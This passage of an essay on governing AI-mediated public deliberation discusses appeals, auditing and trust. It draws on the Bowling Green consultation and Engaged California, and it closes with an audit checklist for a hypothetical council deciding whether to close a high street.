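An appeal is worth offering only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation well. A small council may have nobody who can investigate a complaint about a model's predictions, so it should arrange for someone to do this before announcing the decision. It should also decide what an appeal can change. A factual error might require only a correction, while evidence that the system misread one side's preferences might require a new vote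 on the affected clause. The review after six months lets the council respond to what happens on the street. If the shopkeeper shows that the new loading bay is too far away for her pallets, the council can move the bay without reopening the whole question.

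## Deciding who runs the mediator and who can inspect it

Suppose the shopkeeper appeals because she thinks the system misread opponents of the closure. Anne Holt at the town hall can't check this without the system's predicted rankings, and perhaps only the company that supplied the system has them. The company would then provide the evidence about its own product to a council that has already defended using it. To avoid this, the council has to decide before it signs a contract who will keep the records and who may read them.

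### Whom residents are trusting

When the shopkeeper answers a survey question about whether she trusts the process, she may be thinking of the language model, the company that made it, the staff who organised the meetings or the council that will act on the result. She can sensibly ask whether the company, the staff and the council act in good faith, but that question hardly makes sense for the model.

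Recent evidence suggests that several of them start with little public goodwill. The AI penalty shows that many people are wary of the model. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that holding AI companies accountable for harm was among the three themes with the most support when California consulted its residents about AI. Trust in government is near historic lows in the United States, according to Jeffery Marino and Micah Weinberg in the Miami Herald's *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* But these are attitudes to companies and governments in general, and a resident who distrusts national politicians may still trust Anne Holt.

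Residents who can't judge a model may accept it because they trust the council that chose it. Distrust can also spread from a model to the organisation behind it, as it did with the chatbot in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's campaign study.

The council should therefore ask about trust in each one separately. If losers trust the council but not the company, a different supplier might help. If they distrust the council, a better model will probably make little difference, and they may suspect the council of using it to avoid responsibility.

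### Terms to settle before the first interview

The council can use a commercial model or an open one. A company usually runs a commercial model on its own computers and can update or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and keep a copy. An auditor could then rerun the same version a year later. But the council would need someone able to run an open model, and its training may be just as obscure as a commercial model's.

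The label "open source" can mislead, because an open-source tool may rely on a model that outsiders can't inspect. Sensemaker, a Google tool that sorted residents' ideas in Bowling Green, Kentucky, has open code, but it used Google's commercial model Gemini to do the sorting.

Whoever writes the instructions can bias the result without changing the model. Someone who writes "summarise residents' concerns about how to carry out the closure" has assumed that the street will close. If the council's transport department proposed the closure, it should not write the instructions alone. One resident from each side could read and approve them before the first interview.

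The council can publish the mediator's instructions, model version and settings in full. It can't publish every interview, because neighbours would recognise some participants from details such as a shop's pallets arriving at ten. Each resident should get the record of their own interview, and an auditor should see everything under a duty of confidentiality.

California's experience shows why the auditor should come from outside the council. The state requires its agencies to report "high-risk" automated systems, which assist or replace officials' judgement in important decisions. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state disclosed none in 2025 and six a year later, including some it should have disclosed the first time. A commentary in CalMatters (2026) points out that nobody verifies what agencies report and that they face no penalty for leaving something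 out. A council that audited its own mediator would have the same weakness. It should pay an outside auditor in advance and guarantee the auditor's right to publish.

A human facilitator should be able to stop the system, for example when it announces an agreement that nobody reached. But a facilitator who works for the council and can replace the AI's text could use that power to promote the council's preferred option, so the facilitator should be able to reject the text and hand the question back to residents, but not write a substitute alone.

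### Whether explanations raise trust

Experiments give mixed support to the idea that publishing how a system works earns trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded one another's work and software adjusted the grades for the graders' bias and accuracy. Some students saw only their final grade, others also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw the original grades as well.

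Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Among those who got a lower grade than expected, the explanation raised trust, but adding the original grades cancelled the gain. These students are the closest equivalent to the losing side in a public decision, so a short explanation may matter most to the people a council most needs to reach. The extra detail may have confused students, or it may have given them good grounds to dispute their grade, in which case the lower trust was justified.

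In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen later tested two kinds of transparency: making the algorithm open to inspection and explaining the decision. Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision affected trust more, and some of the added trust extended to the official who used the algorithm. The effects differed between the two scenarios, so an explanation that works for one kind of decision may not work for another. In studies by Lee and colleagues and, more recently, Bohlen and colleagues, explanations made little difference on average.

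A council should have the mediator's records inspected even when a good explanation would be enough to raise trust. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any draft, and only someone with the records can find out whether it is true. The council should judge an explanation by whether it is accurate and helps residents to object, even if trust falls as a result.

### The objection to relying on technology firms

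An audit can show whether a system followed its rules, but some critics question the reasons for using one in the first place. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that using AI tools reduces democracy's problems to technical ones, such as how to moderate more groups or summarise more opinions. In their view, this approach shifts power to the few companies that own the technology and draws attention away from parties, unions and social movements, through which people can collectively pressure governments.

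Like Sætra, they object that the Habermas Machine's participants never argue with one another. They call this "deliberation without citizens" and add that the system treats agreement as the only goal. Palomo Hernández notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the developers also controlled the agenda. A language model generated questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. That is reasonable in an experiment, but if a town used the system this way, the supplier would decide what residents could discuss.

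Participants write the opinions that the statements are based on and the criticisms used to revise them, so Oleart and Palomo Hernández overstate their criticism when they write that participants only rank statements. A council can also use an AI mediator without making agreement the goal, by asking for a slate of statements or publishing dissents.

The argument about corporate power is harder to answer. Palomo Hernández suggests that publicising a socially useful application of AI serves Google's interests, because people who see less risk in AI will demand less regulation. He offers no direct evidence that this was Google's motive, but Google does use public consultation as advertising. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* presents the Bowling Green project as a customer success story and lists the Google products involved.

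Avoiding AI would not remove the problem, since Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticise the consultancies that sell citizens' assemblies to governments. For the high street, their argument implies that the council should also hear from the traders' association and cycling groups, and should not cite the sixty residents chosen by lot as a reason to ignore these groups. The residents speak as individuals, while a traders' association can organise a campaign, hire a lawyer and keep up the pressure after the vote.

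### Rules that outsiders can check

Tessler and colleagues instead propose explicit rules and monitoring, which would let outsiders check parts of the process even though the model itself is opaque. Their 2026 review lists all eleven authors as affiliated with Google DeepMind.

The Habermas Machine chooses among drafts by simulated election, so an auditor who has the predicted ballots can recount them and see which draft another voting rule would have chosen. This isn't possible with a chatbot that just writes a consensus statement, because there are no ballots. To check the predictions, the auditor also needs residents' real rankings.

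The review calls for people to step in when monitoring shows that the system has departed from its aims, but it leaves open who should train and run the system. This matters because a company that monitors its own product is again reporting on itself.

The layered drafting that the review suggests for large groups could also help an auditor. With a thousand residents at tables of ten, combining the tables' statements ten at a time would produce 111 statements. Each would draw on only ten texts, few enough for a person to read and compare.

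Suppose ten of the 111 statements leave out something important. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 93 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the ten, though she must still recognise the omission. Checking a single statement written directly from 1,000 opinions would be far harder. Being easier to check partly makes up for the risk that each layer loses some of a minority's view.

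These proposals address much of the worry about whether a mediator treats participants equally, but they do little about who owns the mediator or who chooses the question. They therefore don't answer Oleart and Palomo Hernández's main objection.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025, it asked residents what they wanted for the area. People submitted short ideas on a website and voted on each other's using Polis, an open-source polling tool. Sensemaker then sorted and summarised the ideas. Participants did not talk to one another, so the process was closer to collecting suggestions than to holding a discussion.

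It is hard to say who ran the county's conversation because accounts differ. Woodruff and Carlson reported for PBS in August 2025 that Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Sensemaker, had approached the county's leader, Doug Gorman. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* describes Jigsaw as launching the conversation with a local consultancy, InnoEngine, while Google Cloud's account credits the county. All of them were involved, but a resident with a complaint would need to know which one was responsible.

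Residents could check much of the public report, *We Asked. You answered*. It marked AI-written summaries with an asterisk, announced that the full data set would be public, and warned readers to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions. However, the project stored no demographic data, so nobody can tell from the records which groups were missing. Volunteers did try to reach a wide range of people, at places such as soup kitchens, farm events and international grocery stores, according to the National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*.

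The report counts 7,890 participants, about one in twenty residents of the county that the consultation covered. Google Cloud describes this as equivalent to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, which is only part of the county. Participants responded to ideas 1,034,868 times, or about 131 times each, so the average person responded to about 3 per cent of the 3,940 ideas. The order in which Polis displayed ideas therefore mattered. According to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, Polis gave most priority to new ideas so that late ones had a chance to collect votes.

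People made the later choices. About 100 volunteers in eight groups combined the public's ideas with their own, and InnoEngine worked with a steering committee to turn the groups' reports into nine priorities. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented these to the county government in April 2026. An audit of the AI alone would miss these choices, and the published votes can show how popular an idea was but not why the volunteers kept or dropped it. The county is also moving ahead with redeveloping its riverfront. Residents supported this, but the county was already planning it, so it is hard to say how much the consultation changed.

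The published evidence on legitimacy is weak. Google Cloud reports that 83 per cent of local residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, but it does not say who conducted the survey or how many people answered. The figure also measures what residents expected before anyone had lost anything. More than half of the ideas had over 80 per cent agreement, which is easier to achieve when nobody has to choose between them or pay for them.

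Woodruff and Carlson interviewed Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer who had stopped engaging with planning meetings because she thought development would go ahead whatever she did. The consultation made her want to share her concerns again. A test of losers' consent, which is missing here, would require interviewing her again after the county approved houses on farmland she wanted to protect.

### Engaged California

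In California, the state government is clearly in charge. Its Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, an online programme that began by asking people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires about recovery. Marino and Weinberg report that more than 900 people took part and weighed 19 policy options. The office then asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and in 2026 it asked all Californians about AI and work.

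The California Office of Data and Innovation has been unusually open about what went wrong when it analysed 2,477 comments from 1,469 state employees. *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that the office first tried to have a language model extract each proposed solution so that staff could count the most popular ones. The comments were too complicated for this, so the office sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead of ranking the solutions.

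Researchers categorised a sample of comments by hand before the AI labelled the rest, and engineers compared the AI's labels with the researchers'. When the AI couldn't classify a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes, which would have inflated the apparent support for every theme if left uncorrected. Staff rewrote the instructions and labelled the remaining difficult cases themselves. Someone who read only the finished report would have had no reason to suspect the error.

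Readers could browse the labelled comments, and the office kept the instructions and model versions to allow a later audit, but someone outside the office still has to carry it out. Valtenbergs and Östling's review of AI platforms likewise warns that users may lose trust in tools that sort opinions for them if they can't see how the sorting works.

Marino, who set up the programme, and Weinberg, who helped design it, write that outside scholars evaluate each consultation, but they don't say what the scholars measured or found. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praised the fire consultation's civil tone and its influence on policy, but called for more representative recruitment and independent evaluation. His assessment is candid, but a designer's review can't replace the evaluation he recommends. Neither article reports whether people who disagreed with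 the recommendations accepted them.

Independence matters even more in the consultation on AI. The questionnaire closed in July, and small-group discussions followed, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). In October the governor's office reported strong support for holding AI companies accountable and regulating where people can use AI, and said the recommendations would add to the governor's existing AI policies. Even if the result is accurate, a technology company that disliked it could point out that the government had asked the question, analysed the answers and announced a conclusion that suited its own programme.

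The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), a bill to make the programme permanent, would address some of this. It would have legislative leaders and a cabinet secretary choose the topics, and would bar outside funders from taking part in that choice or in the deliberation. It would also require the office to report who participated and what became of earlier recommendations. Its main provisions do not include an independent audit of the AI or a survey of people who disagreed with the outcome.

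Inputs also need checking. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) argues that the programme's legitimacy depends on participants trusting that its conclusions are shaped by real people's views, not fabricated ones. But stricter identity checks require the state to hold more personal information, which could discourage people who already distrust it. A separate organisation could confirm that each participant is a real resident without telling the government who said what.

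### An audit list for the high street

The council should agree on the following checks before the first interview, so that the supplier knows which records to keep.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who chose the question and which options they excluded | Minutes and emails from the planning stage | The council settled the main issue before consulting anyone |
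| Read the supplier's contract and the list of funders | Both documents in full | Someone with a stake in the result had influence, or the supplier can reuse the interviews for its own purposes |
| Compare the published instructions with those the system used | Dated instructions and settings | Someone changed the instructions after seeing residents' opinions |
| Match each interview to an invited resident | The invitation list, in confidence | Fabricated or duplicate opinions |
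| Run the same interviews through the system ten times | A saved copy of the model, or a guarantee that the version stays available | The statement depends heavily on chance |
| Run invented interviews, first with a few opponents of closure and then with equally few supporters | Access to the system | The system gives one side's minority less space than the other's |
| Recount the predicted ballots and compare them with residents' real rankings | Both sets of rankings | A counting error, or less accurate predictions for some residents |
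| Trace 50 randomly chosen objections from the interviews to the final statement | Interviews, summaries and every draft | The system lost or distorted objections, and shows at which stage |
| Review each time that staff overruled the system, or declined to | The facilitators' log and recordings | Staff favoured one side, or approved whatever the AI wrote |
| Survey losers and people who dropped out | Contact details, with consent | Low acceptance that a high average satisfaction score conceals |
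| Compare the recommendations with what the council has done after a year | The decision and spending records | The council used the consultation mainly for publicity |

A small council may not be able to afford all of these checks. It should start by tracing objections and surveying people on the losing side, which take little technical skill and test what matters most to the shopkeeper. Councils that use the same system could share the cost of the technical checks, but they would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model or a council changed the instructions.
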